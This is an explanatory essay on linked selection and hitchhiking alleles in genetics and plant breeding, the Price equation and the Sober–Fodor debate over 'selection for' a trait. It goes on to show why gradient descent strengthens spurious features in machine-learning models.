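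The human figure agrees with *Pervasive Hitchhiking at Coding and Regulatory Sites in Humans* (2009), which estimated an average loss of about 6% by comparing diversity at different distances from important sequences. But *Widespread Genomic Signatures of Natural Selection in Hominid Evolution*, also from 2009, estimated a loss of 19% to 26% for the chromosomes other than X and Y. That study fitted background selection to the actual positions of conserved DNA, which has changed little between species and so probably has a function. The 94% calculation spreads harmful mutations evenly along the chromosome and ignores differences between chromosomes, so it may miss much of the loss in regions with many genes and little recombination. However, the fitted model needed an implausibly high rate of harmful mutation, which suggests that some of the loss it attributed to background selection came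 from other processes.

More recent maps still find a large role for background selection. In the 2023 analysis that found no sign of sweeps across the human genome as a whole, background selection alone explained about 60% of the variation in diversity between stretches of one million letters. Fanny Pouyet and her colleagues concluded in 2018 that more than 95% of the human genome is affected either by background selection or by biased gene conversion, in which DNA repair favours the letters G and C over A and T. That figure measures how much of the genome is affected, and a region can count as affected even if it has lost very little diversity.

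Harmful mutations on other chromosomes also reduce neutral diversity. An individual with many harmful mutations leaves fewer offspring, and so passes on fewer copies of all its neutral alleles, wherever they are in the genome. Recombination separates alleles on different chromosomes half the time in each generation, so each association is brief, but there are a great many of them. Charlesworth estimated that unlinked harmful mutations remove about 5% of diversity in a typical fly or mammal. *Background Selection From Unlinked Sites Causes Nonindependent Evolution of Deleterious Mutations* (2024) found in simulations that unlinked mutations reduce diversity more than linked ones once U for the whole genome is above 1, and current estimates of U for humans are about 2.

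### Lewontin's paradox

Maynard Smith and Haigh set out to explain why protein surveys found similar variation in species with very different population sizes. Geneticists call this problem Lewontin's paradox, after Richard Lewontin, who pointed out in 1974 that if drift alone determined diversity, the data would imply that humans, mice, fruit flies and horseshoe crabs had population sizes within a factor of four of each other.

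Part of the answer is that drift depends on effective population size, which can be far below the number of living individuals when populations crash occasionally or a few parents have most of the offspring. Linked selection is another possible answer, and sweeps are a promising candidate because, under the formula for genetic draft in the previous section, diversity levels off as the population grows.

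Background selection is a weaker candidate. The ratio exp(−U/R) does not contain the population size, so background selection removes the same share of diversity from two species with the same U and R, whatever their population sizes. In the 2024 simulations of unlinked mutations, a fivefold change in population size also made no significant difference. And the reductions would have to be enormous. A thousandfold cut in diversity requires a U/R of about 6.9, but U/R is about 0.8 on an arm of a large fruit fly chromosome.

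Linked selection could still reduce diversity more in abundant species if they had shorter maps. Vince Buffalo tested this in *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size* (2021), combining published diversity measurements for 172 kinds of animals with his own estimates of their population sizes. Diversity varied over about three orders of magnitude, and population size over about twelve. Abundant species did tend to have shorter maps. But even when he assumed strong and frequent selection, with both sweeps and background selection, the models predicted far more diversity in abundant species than they have.

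His estimates of animal numbers are rough, since he had to infer most of them from body size and geographic range. But even a hundredfold error would not close a gap this large.

Brian Charlesworth and Jeffrey Jensen offered another explanation in *How can we resolve Lewontin's paradox?* (2022), arguing that many species may be far from their equilibrium diversity. After a population crash, neutral diversity takes a number of generations comparable to the population size to recover, and a species with billions of members may never get that long between crashes.

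Another possibility is that the usual measurements miss some of the diversity, because they compare each individual's DNA to a reference genome and leave out sequences that do not match it well enough. In 2025 Roberts and Josephs measured diversity in 98 plant species by counting short strings of DNA, which needs no reference genome. This estimate rose more steeply with indicators of population size than the standard measure. That would make the paradox smaller in plants, but the counts also include differences such as repeated or missing stretches of DNA, which the neutral prediction for single letters does not cover.

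### Linkage drag in plant breeding

Plant breeders often want to move a single gene, usually for disease resistance, from a wild relative into a crop. They cross the two plants, pick offspring that have the gene, and cross those with the crop again. Each such backcross halves the wild plant's contribution on chromosomes other than the one with the gene. After six backcrosses, only about one locus in 64 on those chromosomes still has a wild allele.

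Wild DNA is harder to remove from the chromosome with the wanted gene, because the breeder keeps choosing plants that have that gene. Linkage drag is the breeders' term for the unwanted effects of the wild DNA around the gene.

A locus at a recombination rate x from the gene still has its wild allele after t backcrosses if no exchange has separated the two, which has a probability of (1 − x)^t, or about e^(−tx). Adding this up over all distances gives the average length of wild DNA on one side of the gene:

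∫ e^(−tx) dx = 1/t,

with x running from zero to infinity. Both sides together come to 2/t Morgans. After six backcrosses this is about 33 centimorgans. Real chromosomes end somewhere, but for a gene in the middle of a chromosome one Morgan long, the average is still about 32.

The linked segment shrinks slowly because its length is proportional to 1/t after t backcrosses. Its average length is about 17 centimorgans after 12 backcrosses, and reaching one centimorgan would take 200. The tomato has roughly 35,000 genes on a map of about 1,300 centimorgans, so a segment of 33 centimorgans would hold several hundred genes. The breeder determines how many generations there are for recombination to shorten the segment, whereas in a sweep the strength of selection determines this.

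Young and Tanksley (1989), in *RFLP analysis of the size of chromosomal segments retained around the Tm-2 locus of tomato during backcross breeding*, measured the wild chromosome segment that tomato varieties had kept around *Tm-2*, a gene from a wild relative that protects against tobacco mosaic virus. The segment was about 4 centimorgans long in one variety and more than 51 in another. One variety still had the entire wild arm of the chromosome after 11 backcrosses, when the formula gives an average of 18 centimorgans. The formula describes an average over many breeding programmes, and a breeder who does not check the segment's length can easily end up with a much longer one.

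Another tomato gene, *I-3*, shows the harm such a segment can do. It protects against race 3 of the Fusarium wilt fungus, which enters through the roots and blocks the vessels that carry water. Breeders moved *I-3* from the wild species *Solanum pennellii* into chromosome 7 of cultivated tomatoes. Tomatoes with the gene tended to have smaller fruit, and in 2014 Hutton, Scott and Vallad reported that they were also more susceptible to bacterial spot, a disease that damages leaves and fruit and is a serious problem for growers in Florida.

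Plants with *I-3* may have gotten sicker because the gene itself makes them more sensitive to the bacteria, which would be pleiotropy, or because of a different *S. pennellii* gene nearby. Telling these explanations apart requires varying *I-3* and the wild DNA around it separately.

Li, Chitwood and colleagues (2018), in *Linkage between the I-3 gene for resistance to Fusarium wilt race 3 and increased sensitivity to bacterial spot in tomato*, concluded that linkage drag, not pleiotropy, caused the increased sensitivity, and that a shorter segment around the gene might solve the problem. Breeders can shorten the segment by selecting plants in which recombination occurred close to the gene. Until they do, growers who choose wilt resistance also get the sensitivity to bacterial spot.

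Linkage drag can occur without a cross to a wild relative. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Rewiring of the Fruit Metabolome in Tomato Breeding*, compared the genomes, gene activity and chemical make-up of hundreds of tomato types. Breeders had long selected for bigger fruit, and some alleles that changed the fruit's chemistry spread because they were near the alleles that increased its size. Resistance genes from wild relatives had also changed the fruit's chemistry. Breeders were not selecting for most of these changes, and those who judged their plants by size, yield and health would not have noticed many of them.

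## The difference between a favoured trait and one that only spreads with it

When tomato breeders bred for bigger fruit, alleles that changed the fruit's chemistry spread too. In one evolved yeast population, a mutation in *ELO1* reached every cell although it had no effect on growth. Its frequency rose together with those of mutations that did help the cells. A short piece of algebra shows why frequencies alone can't distinguish a trait that causes success from one that spreads with it. In 2007, philosophers began to dispute whether natural selection involves any such difference at all.

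### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. Suppose a population has n individuals. Individual i has a trait value z_i and leaves w_i offspring, whose own trait values average z_i + Δz_i. A bar, as in w̄ and z̄, stands for an average over the n individuals, and so does E( ). The next generation has n w̄ members, so its average trait value is

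z̄′ = Σ w_i(z_i + Δz_i) / (n w̄) = [E(wz) + E(wΔz)] / w̄.

Subtracting z̄ gives the change. Since E(wz) − w̄ z̄ is the definition of the covariance between w and z,

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. The second term covers changes in the trait between parent and offspring, for example through mutation. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) derives the equation in much the same way but measures fitness relative to the average, so w̄ equals 1 and drops out.

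An allele's frequency is the simplest case. Count copies of a locus instead of individuals, and let z be 1 for copies that are the allele and 0 for the rest. The average of z is then the allele's frequency p. Unless a mutation occurs, the descendants of a copy are the same allele, so the second term vanishes and

Δp = Cov(w, z)/w̄.

If copies of a favoured allele B, at frequency p, leave 1 + s descendants on average and other copies leave 1, the covariance between carrying B and number of descendants is s p(1 − p), and the mean number of descendants, w̄, is 1 + sp. The change in p over one generation is the covariance divided by w̄. When s is small, this is approximately s p(1 − p), the growth equation for a selective sweep. With s = 0.025 and p = 10%, the frequency rises to about 10.22% in one generation.

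Now take a neutral allele *a* at a neighbouring locus. On average, the success of its copies depends only on whether they sit next to B, so its covariance with fitness is

Cov(w, z_a) = s (p_aB − p_a p),

where p_a is the frequency of *a* and p_aB is the share of chromosomes that carry both alleles. The bracket measures the linkage disequilibrium between them, and it is the same quantity that appears squared in the formula for r². In any one generation, *a* therefore rises at some fraction of B's rate. The fraction equals the frequency of *a* among chromosomes with B minus its frequency among chromosomes without B.

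If every chromosome with B carries *a*, and so do 30% of the others, *a* rises 70% as fast as B. If *a* occurs on all the chromosomes with B and on no others, the two alleles have the same covariance with fitness and rise at the same rate. The T and A alleles in the Persian sample were on the same three chromosomes, so their covariance with fitness would have been the same no matter how many children their carriers had.

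The equation holds for any population because it assumes nothing about why some individuals leave more offspring than others. Frank calls it simply a notational description of change. Its w is the number of offspring that individuals actually left, including differences due to luck. Because of genetic drift, even a neutral allele with no favoured neighbour will usually have some covariance with fitness in a small population. Soubki and colleagues apply the equation to language models, where a feature's covariance with success also doesn't show that the feature caused the success.

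### Separating correlated traits by regression

In 1983 the evolutionary biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published a method for splitting a trait's association with fitness into two parts, one due to the trait itself and one due to correlated traits. It requires measuring several traits and fitness in the same individuals.

Let w now be relative fitness, which averages 1. The total association of a trait with fitness is S = Cov(w, z), the selection term of the Price equation. To divide it up, one fits a regression of fitness on all the traits at once. With two traits this is

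w = 1 + β₁(z₁ − z̄₁) + β₂(z₂ − z̄₂) + e,

where e is whatever the two traits leave unexplained. The coefficient β₁ is the change in fitness that goes with one more unit of the first trait when the second stays the same. Taking the covariance of both sides with each trait in turn gives

S₁ = β₁ Var(z₁) + β₂ Cov(z₁, z₂)
S₂ = β₁ Cov(z₁, z₂) + β₂ Var(z₂).

In matrix form this is S = Pβ, where P is the matrix of trait variances and covariances. The separate effects are therefore β = P⁻¹S. Frank derives the same product of a covariance matrix and regression coefficients directly from the Price equation.

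Suppose that leg length and wing length in some bird have a correlation of 0.9, and that a biologist has scaled both to a variance of 1. Longer legs raise relative fitness by 0.2 per unit, and wing length has no effect. The total association is then 0.2 for legs and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for wings. Looked at separately, both traits seem to matter, and nearly equally. The regression separates them:

β(legs) = (0.2 − 0.9 × 0.18)/(1 − 0.9²) = 0.038/0.19 = 0.2
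β(wings) = (0.18 − 0.9 × 0.2)/(1 − 0.9²) = 0.

The small denominator makes the estimates sensitive to chance. To get the same precision as with uncorrelated traits, the biologist needs about five times as many birds if the correlation is 0.9, and about 50 times as many if it is 0.99. If the correlation is exactly 1, the denominator is zero, and any two coefficients that add up to 0.2 fit the data equally well, however many birds the biologist catches.

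More often, the biologist has not measured the trait that matters. Without leg measurements, the regression gives wings a coefficient of 0.18, and the biologist cannot detect the mistake from the data. Adding other traits may not help. Suppose the biologist measures wings and tails, which each have a correlation of 0.9 with leg length and are correlated with each other only through it. The regression then gives each a coefficient of about 0.1, although neither has any effect.

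Measurement error has a similar effect. If the errors in measuring leg length have a quarter of the variance of leg length itself, the coefficient for legs falls to about 0.09 and the one for wings rises to about 0.10, so the useless trait has the slightly larger coefficient. The missing cause can also be something other than a trait. If well-fed birds grow longer wings and also raise more chicks, wing length will have a positive coefficient unless the regression also includes their diet.

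### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it in a 1984 book, and restated the distinction in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008). There is selection of a trait if individuals that have it are fitter on average than individuals that lack it, and selection for it if having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better. A positive covariance between the trait and fitness in the Price equation is enough for selection of the trait, but selection for it also requires that the trait cause the higher fitness.

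Sober illustrates the difference with a toy containing several disks, one above the other, with holes that get smaller from top to bottom. The toy also holds big red balls, medium yellow balls and small green balls. Shaking it upright leaves the red balls at the top, the yellow ones in the middle and the green ones at the bottom. Every ball at the bottom is both small and green, so there is selection of small balls and of green balls. But there is selection for small size only, because a ball's width determines whether it fits through a hole, and a small ball painted red would also reach the bottom.

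The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, so these two traits occur together, and only in animals with hearts. If animals with hearts leave more offspring, both traits become more common, but presumably only the pumping helps. Sober counts pleiotropy and genetic hitchhiking as further ways a trait can spread without being selected for.

### Fodor's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *Against Darwinism* (2008) that the theory of natural selection cannot use this distinction. He developed the argument with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). One of his examples is a frog that snaps at flies. If nearly all small black dots in the air are flies, a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at black dots catch the same number of flies. Fodor asks how selection could have favoured one aim over the other.

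Sober set out the argument step by step in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010), using two traits, T and T*, that always occur together in a population.

1. If there is selection for T but not for T*, a statement about what would happen in other circumstances must be true: if the two traits came apart, T would spread and T* would not.
2. Such a statement can be true only if natural selection is an agent with intentions, or if there are laws about which traits selection favours.
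3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no laws about which traits selection favours.
5. Therefore there is never selection for T but not for T*.

Fodor supports the second step with the example of a woman who grows zinnias for the market. She picks the ones that sell best, and these also happen to have the most elaborate roots. She is selecting for market value, because her intentions settle what she would do if the best-selling zinnias had short roots. Nature has no intentions, so only a law could settle what would be selected in such a case. For the fourth step, he argues that whether a trait helps depends on almost everything else about the animal and its surroundings. Being green may hide an animal on a green background but may also hide it from mates. There is no general truth that big animals do better than small ones, or the reverse.

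Sober accepts the first and third steps and rejects the other two. He argues against the second using Fodor's own remarks about the toy. Fodor agrees that the toy does not sort by colour, and explains this by how its mechanism works. A mechanism is neither a mind nor, on Fodor's account, a law of selection. If the way the holes work is enough to settle which trait the toy sorts by, the way predators find their prey should be enough to settle which trait is selected for in nature.

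Sober challenges the fourth step with an example of a law, R. A. Fisher's model of the sex ratio. If mating is random, sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, and males outnumber females, there will be selection for producing daughters. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so members of the scarcer sex have more offspring on average. The model refers to no particular species and describes what would happen even in populations that don't exist. One could object that it is mathematics and not a law of nature. Sober answers that the fourth step is wrong if mathematical truths count as laws, and the second step is wrong if they don't.

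In an update for the paperback, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini replied to their critics that the law of gravity depends only on masses and distances, whereas laws of selection would need an entry for every kind of creature and every kind of environment. They may be right that biology has few laws that general. But their conclusion also requires the second step, and the toy case is a clear counterexample to that step.

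In *It Got Eaten*, the philosopher Godfrey-Smith avoids the question of laws by following a single animal. Suppose that an animal's skin colour and the colour of some internal organ always go together. A predator sees an animal whose skin doesn't match its surroundings, and eats it. The animal's skin colour contributed to its death, but the organ's colour did not. The same can be true of a thousand animals, and over the generations this changes what the population looks like. He adds that if the word "selection" seems to imply an agent, one can describe the same events without it.

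Ned Block and Philip Kitcher took Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini to claim that there is no fact about which of two correlated traits causes success. That would be a problem for every science that tries to tell causes from correlations. In the update, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini call this view preposterous and say they never held it. They agree that one of the traits may be the cause, and that a scientist can find out which by suppressing one and leaving the other. They argue that natural selection can't do the same, because it runs no experiments and can respond only to the correlation between traits and fitness, which is the same for both.

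This version drops most of what made the argument alarming. Godfrey-Smith answers that if T makes animals leave more offspring and T* has no effect, nothing more is needed for selection to favour T and not T*. Sober similarly argues that selection for T consists in T causing success, so no mechanism connecting the two could be missing.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini object that this makes the theory circular. If "there was selection for T" means "T caused reproductive success", then the success of T cannot explain why there was selection for it. But biologists mostly want to explain why a trait became common. "It became common because it helped its carriers reproduce" is a substantive explanation that can be false, as it is for the *ELO1* mutation.

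Fodor relied on the distinction himself. In a letter replying to an earlier article of his (*London Review of Books*, Letters, 2007), the philosopher Tim Lewens pointed out that Fodor had described curly tails in domesticated animals as a trait that does not enhance fitness but is linked to tameness, which does. This contrast depends on how each trait affects fitness, not on what the breeder had in mind.

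Part of Fodor's argument still holds. If two traits always occur together, they have the same frequency and the same covariance with fitness, so we cannot use Lande and Arnold's method to tell which one selection favours. There may be a fact about which trait matters, but we cannot learn it from any record of which individuals succeeded. The same problem arises when features are perfectly correlated in a network's training data.

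### Changing one trait alone

To tell a favoured trait from one that only spreads with it, scientists can change one trait, leave everything else as it is, and see whether success changes, as Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept. Sober notes that if two genes always occur together, a geneticist can disable the first, then the second, then both, and compare how the organisms do. Malte Andersson applied the same test when he glued extra feathers to the tails of male widowbirds. The yeast researchers came close to this test by crossing evolved strains with their ancestor.

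Random assignment solves the problem of the unmeasured trait. If an experimenter gives longer tails to birds chosen at random, those birds will be no better fed and have no longer legs than the others, except by chance. Any further difference in success comes from the tails or from the procedure of attaching them.

But the test has limits. Two traits may matter only in combination, like the mutations in *HSL7* and *KEL1* in yeast. The result also depends on what replaces the trait. Dyeing a white animal green shows only how white compares with green, and cream might have done as well as white. An experiment on living animals shows what helps them now, which may differ from what helped their ancestors.

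It can also be hard to change only one thing. In the textbook case of a trait spreading under selection, a dark-winged form of the peppered moth became common after industrial soot blackened tree trunks, because birds could no longer see it easily. But Richard Lewontin, in his review of Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's book for The New York Review of Books, points out that the dark form's caterpillars differ too. If the mutation also affects the caterpillars, disabling it would test both effects at once. Painting the wings of light moths would test wing colour separately.

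Fodor challenged his opponents to say whether polar bears were selected for being white or for matching their background. Lewens considers what would happen if someone dyed the bears green. If they did just as well, whiteness would only have accompanied some other trait, such as warm fur. If they did worse, the result would not separate the two traits, because a green bear in the snow is not white and does not match its background. Lewens sees no problem in this, since bears match the background by being white. In another letter, the philosopher Simon Blackburn separates the two traits by comparing environments. Animals such as mountain hares change colour with the seasons. Camouflage helps them all year, but being white helps only against a white background.

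A full test therefore varies the environment as well as the trait. Together, the two changes sort traits into three kinds:

| Kind of trait | Changing it alone in the present environment | Changing it alone in other environments | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended cause | Success falls | Success still falls | Detecting the cow in a picture |
| Proxy | Success falls | Little effect, or success rises | Detecting the grass behind the cow |
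| Hitchhiker | No effect, or success rises | Needs testing separately | The *ELO1* mutation in yeast |

The intended cause is the trait that a system's designers or a plant's breeders want success to depend on. Natural selection has no designer, so the nearest equivalent there is a trait that helps regardless of local circumstances, such as camouflage. A proxy also causes success, but only because of some feature of the present environment. White fur is a proxy for camouflage, and so are the peppered moth's dark wings, which would make it conspicuous on a trunk covered in pale lichen.

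A hitchhiker does not cause success, even in the present environment. Losing it may increase success, because some hitchhikers are harmful, such as the *Solanum pennellii* DNA that makes tomatoes more sensitive to bacterial spot.

Whether a trait is favoured or only spreads with a favoured one depends on the environment and the measure of success. If success means mating, the male widowbird's long tail is a cause of it. Whether the tail also raises the number of surviving offspring depends on how much it harms the bird in other ways.

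Soubki and colleagues define a hitchhiker by what the reward function explicitly targets, not by what earns reward, so their definition does not separate the last two kinds. It includes both traits that earn reward indirectly and traits that earn none. If we instead test whether changing the trait alone changes the reward, the first are proxies and only the second are hitchhikers.

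## Why gradient descent strengthens features that only correlate with the label

A spurious feature gains weight during training because it helps predict the model's remaining error. This is easiest to see in linear regression, where the gradient descent update for each feature's weight fits on one line.

### The gradient as a covariance

Suppose that a model predicts a label y by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up, so that its prediction is f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. Take half the average squared error as the loss, L = ½E[(y − f)²], where E( ) is the average over the training examples. Gradient descent moves the weight of feature j in the direction

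−∂L/∂w_j = E[(y − f) x_j].

In a linear or logistic model, gradient descent changes a feature's weight in proportion to the average, over training examples, of the feature times the error (the label minus the prediction). If the feature averages zero, this average equals the covariance between the feature and the error. The weight therefore increases when the feature tends to be high in examples where the prediction is too low. The update does not depend on why the feature and the error are correlated.

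The Price equation has a similar form, since selection changes an allele's frequency in proportion to the allele's covariance with fitness. But fitness covers everything that affects an organism's success, while the gradient uses only the error left after all the features have contributed. The update to one feature's weight can therefore shrink or reverse as another feature's weight grows.

If all weights start at zero, the initial error is the label itself, so the first update to each feature's weight is proportional to the feature's total association with the label, S. The weights stop changing when the remaining error has no covariance with any feature, which happens when S = Pw, where P is the matrix of the features' variances and covariances. The final weights are then w = P⁻¹S, which are the separate effects that Lande and Arnold's regression estimates. So every feature correlated with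 the label gains weight at first, but training that runs to the end separates their effects as well as the regression does.

Gradient descent changes each parameter of a neural network in proportion to the average product of the error and the derivative of the network's output with respect to that parameter. The same holds for classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, if the error is defined as the label (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability.

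Schaub (2019), in *What are Neural Networks made of?*, likened a gradient step, which strengthens features that correlate with the target but do not yet have enough weight, to selection in genetic programming, a method that evolves computer programs by keeping and recombining the best ones. His paper is speculative and contains no experiments. In his account, a feature stops gaining strength once it has enough weight, whereas a favoured allele under natural selection keeps spreading until it reaches fixation.

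### A shortcut that grows and then fades

Take two features with a variance of 1. The core feature equals the label, and the spurious feature has a correlation of 0.9 with it. Both weights start at zero, and the steps are so small that training is effectively continuous, a limit known as gradient flow. Time t is then the number of steps times the step size. The covariance formula gives

dw_core/dt = 1 − w_core − 0.9 w_sp
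dw_sp/dt = 0.9 − 0.9 w_core − w_sp.

At t = 0 the spurious weight grows 90% as fast as the core weight. To solve the equations, add them and subtract them. The sum of the weights approaches 1 at a rate of 1.9, and the difference approaches 1 at a rate of 0.1. Half the sum minus half the difference is the spurious weight:

w_sp = ½[e^(−0.1t) − e^(−1.9t)].

It rises to about 0.40 near t = 1.6, when the core weight is about 0.55, and then decays towards zero. It is still 0.18 at t = 10 and 0.025 at t = 30.

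The spurious weight rises and then falls because the two changes happen at different rates. Raising both weights together is fast because it removes most of the error. Shifting weight from the spurious feature to the core one is 19 times slower because it helps only to the extent that the two features differ. By the time the spurious weight peaks, the loss has already fallen by 96%. Someone who stops training because the loss has nearly levelled off would get a model that relies heavily on the spurious feature.

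A stronger correlation makes the correction slower. At a correlation of 0.99, the spurious weight peaks at 0.48 and takes about 70 units of time to fall by half. At exactly 1, the two features have the same values in every example, and the correction never happens. As with the birds' legs and wings, many pairs of weights fit equally well, since any two that add up to 1 give zero error. But in gradient descent from zero, both weights start equal and always have equal gradients, so each settles at one half.

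Noise can also keep the spurious weight from vanishing. Suppose both features equal the label plus independent noise with a variance of 0.5. Both weights then settle at 0.4, however long training lasts, because averaging two noisy measurements predicts the label better than using one. The lowest possible loss is 0.167 with the core feature alone and 0.1 with both.

A model can rely on the spurious feature in both cases, but for different reasons. If the core feature predicts the label imperfectly, the best possible predictor on the training distribution also uses the spurious feature. If the core feature is perfect, the best predictor ignores the spurious feature, so a model relies on it only because training stopped early or something prevented the correction.

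### Penalties on large weights

A ridge penalty (also called weight decay) is one thing that prevents the correction. It adds a constant times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Two weights of 0.5 have a smaller sum of squares than weights of 1 and 0, so the penalty favours splitting the weight between the features. In the example with correlation 0.9, adding 0.05 times the sum of squares to the loss leaves the spurious weight at 0.225 permanently.

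Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analyzed this in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* for inputs with many core and many spurious components. They replace the core part of an input with an unrelated one, such as a boat with a truck against the same blue background, and measure how much the model's output still varies with the original label. When there is enough data for a unique solution, this dependence is zero on average without a penalty, but it is generally positive with one.

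They also prove that, given enough data and some conditions on the features, the penalty that gives the lowest loss on ordinary test data lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and increases with the penalty. With limited data, a moderate penalty reduces errors due to noise, and the background helps compensate for the smaller weight on the boat. Choosing the penalty that does best on ordinary test data therefore tends to produce a model that relies somewhat on the shortcut.

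### Why classifiers may keep the shortcut

Gradient descent on squared error keeps adjusting the weights until the prediction equals the label. With cross-entropy, however, an example that the network classifies correctly with 99.9% confidence has an error of only 0.001. If a shortcut gets most examples to that confidence, little error remains to strengthen the core feature.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. It found that when every example in a class has one feature and only some have a second, the common feature slows the learning of the rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. It proved that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength in the neural tangent kernel regime, an approximation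 for very wide networks in which the output depends linearly on the parameters.

The paper's simplest experiment uses points in a plane. When a straight line could not separate the two classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not change this. Replacing the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the size of the network's outputs did help, which keeps the network from becoming so confident that the errors vanish.

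Starvation explains why the first feature a network learns can block the others, but not which feature it learns first. That depends partly on scale. Suppose two features both match the label perfectly, but one has values ten times as large. The gradient on its weight is always ten times as large, so its weight ends up ten times as large, and its contribution to the output a hundred times as large.

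A feature's simplicity is another reason gradient descent strengthens it. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Shah and colleagues (2020) in which every input joined two pictures. One class had a handwritten 0 next to a car, and the other had a handwritten 1 next to a truck. Either picture was enough to identify the class, but the networks relied entirely on the digits, and replacing the vehicle made no difference. Using larger networks, adding regularisation or combining several networks did not change this. The 2026 paper also reports a way of finding networks that use the vehicles, so the preference for digits is not a limit on what such networks can represent.

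Researchers disagree about what causes the preference for simple features. According to *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), optimisers that don't use gradients also favour simple solutions, possibly because these solutions take up far more of the parameter space. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports an argument that even networks with random weights have the bias. If either account is right, a blind search by mutation and selection over the same networks would also tend to find shortcuts, and the bias would be weak evidence about gradient descent in particular.

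### Maximum margins and spare parameters

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed that a classifier can rely on a shortcut even when a core feature determines the label exactly. Their linear model had 300 input features: the label itself (+1 or −1), a shortcut that agreed with the label in 90% of the 1,000 training examples, and 298 features of random noise. They multiplied the shortcut by ten so that gradient descent would learn it quickly.

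After 50,000 passes through the data, the model classified every training example correctly, with a loss of about one billionth. On test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing.

The margin on a training example is the label times the model's output, so it is positive for a correct answer and larger for a more confident one. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so the weights keep growing, and their proportions approach those of the maximum-margin classifier. This classifier has the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Because of the scaling, a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut changes the output as much as a weight of 1 on the core feature, so using the shortcut adds little to that sum. The shortcut gives the wrong answer for about 100 training examples,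 but small weights on the noise features are enough to memorise those.

Puli and colleagues prove that the model depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature when few training examples contradict the shortcut, the shortcut's scale is large and there are enough noise features. This can happen even when the model has fewer parameters than there are training examples.

They also prove that with fewer features than examples, a linear model that gives every example the same margin uses only the core feature. This helps explain why the regression above differs from a classifier. Squared error on labels of +1 and −1 is zero only if every margin is exactly 1, while cross-entropy can approach zero with very unequal margins. They propose a loss that starts to rise again once the margin passes a threshold, which reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks.

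Extra parameters make it easier for a model to memorise exceptions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that enlarging a model well past the point where it fits all the training data can lower its average test error but raise its error on minority groups, the examples that go against the spurious correlation. They traced this to models' tendency to memorise as few examples as possible, since a model that uses the spurious feature for the majority only has to memorise the minority. Giving the minority more weight in the loss did not help large models, but discarding part of the majority did, though it left less training data.

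Bombari and Mondelli connect this to the ridge penalty. They studied a model that passes the input through a very large number of fixed random features and trains only the final weights. Even without a penalty, this model behaves like linear regression with one. The size of the hidden penalty depends on the activation function, the nonlinear function the model applies to each feature. They found clear reliance on the spurious feature with an activation that implies a penalty of about 0.05, and almost none with one that implies about 0.005. In this model, the correction fails because of the architecture, even though no one added a penalty.

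### What theory since 2025 adds

Much of the earlier theory treated networks as linear in their parameters. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) followed a two-layer nonlinear network through the whole of training. The label is +1 when two ±1 inputs differ and −1 when they are the same. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of examples.

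By the covariance formula, the shortcut should get a stronger push than the core rule at the start of training. Neither core input correlates with the label by itself, because knowing one does not help predict whether the two differ. The shortcut's covariance with the label is 1 − 2λ, or 0.8 if λ = 0.1. The core rule pushes a hidden unit only if that unit already responds to a combination of the core inputs, and random starting weights make such responses small.

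LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the shortcut's weight grows exponentially in a first phase. In a second phase, its growth slows because most examples already have a large margin, but the core feature stays suppressed. If λ shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and zero on the minority. This happens even with an amount of data that would be enough to learn the core rule if there were no shortcut.

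For a fixed λ, the evidence is only preliminary. The network seems to learn the core rule eventually, in a separate set of hidden units, but keeps the shortcut. In the two-feature regression, by contrast, the core feature replaces the shortcut. When a network has room for both, there may be no pressure to drop the one it learned first.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that very wide networks learn the shortcut first if β^s(2α − 1) > β^c. Here β^s and β^c are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and 2α − 1 is the correlation between the label and a shortcut that agrees with it in a share α of examples. Linear regression gives a condition of the same form. At the start of training, the change in output per standard deviation of a feature grows at a rate equal to the feature's variance times its correlation with the label.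 In the data that Puli and colleagues used, this rate is 100 × 0.8 = 80 for the shortcut and 1 for the core feature.

The amount of training data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The length of the description is

L(p) + N·D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule p, N is the number of examples, and D(p) is the number of extra bits per example that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. A shortcut has a low L and a higher D. If the core rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.1 bits per example, it becomes the shorter description at 100,000 examples.

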